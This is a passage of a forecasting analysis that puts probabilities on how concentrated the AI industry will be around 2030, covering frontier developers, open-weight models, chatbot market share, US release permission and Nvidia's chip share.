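| Models and chatbots | Three largest developers take over two-thirds of revenue | 70% |
| Open-weight models | Average lag of less than a year | 57% |
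| Consumer chatbots | One company has more than half of use | 45% |
| US law | Strongest models need government permission before release | 35% |

The forecast for frontier models depends mostly on whether the cost of a leading training run grows faster than customers' spending. If it does through 2028, the chance of four or more developers near the front is perhaps 20 per cent. If spending keeps up, the chance is about 50 per cent. The two conditions look about equally likely, which gives an overall chance of 35 per cent. Wang and Chen cite a Goldman Sachs model in which yearly spending on AI infrastructure rises from $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031, or about 16 per cent a year. At that rate, training costs could not triple every year for long, which is one reason not to put the chance of fewer than four developers above 65 per cent.

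The open-weight figure depends on the law as well as the technology. Suppose there is an 85 per cent chance that the United States or China still lets developers publish near-frontier weights in 2030. The chance of a lag under a year is then perhaps 65 per cent, because training costs are rising and Chinese developers may decide to sell their best models instead. If both countries have stopped it, the chance is about 10 per cent. Together these give

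0.85 × 0.65 + 0.15 × 0.10 ≈ 57%

HSBC forecasts that OpenAI will hold just over half of the consumer chatbot market, but Google can promote Gemini on billions of phones. *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future*, a study of app-store data for seven AI assistants from May 2023 to December 2025, found that ChatGPT had by far the largest share. It also found that big launches tended to coincide with growth in the whole category and took few customers from rivals. Launches may take more customers from rivals once most people have an assistant.

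If the lag on the same index grew in both 2027 and 2028 while a leading developer kept its best model for its own use, that would be the strongest sign that AI was speeding up its own development. The chance of a single developer at the front should then rise from 15 to about 40 per cent. One long lead would not be enough evidence, because GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year after its release in March 2023. If a leading developer failed or merged with another, the chance of four or more developers at the front should fall to perhaps 20 per cent.

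More than 60 per cent of Brandt and Segal's respondents said that nationalising a leading laboratory, or a serious AI accident, would concentrate the ability to build frontier models. Either event should raise the figure for government permission well above half. In October 2025, 82 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) gave a 20 per cent chance of a takeover before 2029. A binding US-China agreement to stop the release of near-frontier weights would cut the open-weight figure to about 10 per cent, while an open model that held first place for two months would raise it to 80 per cent or more.

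For chips, the main indicator is Nvidia's share of the computing power shipped each year, which was 66 per cent in late 2025. If that share is still above 60 per cent at the end of 2028, the estimated probability that it is above half in 2030 should rise to about 75 per cent. If Google and Amazon have brought the share below 50 per cent by then, the probability should fall to about 15 per cent.
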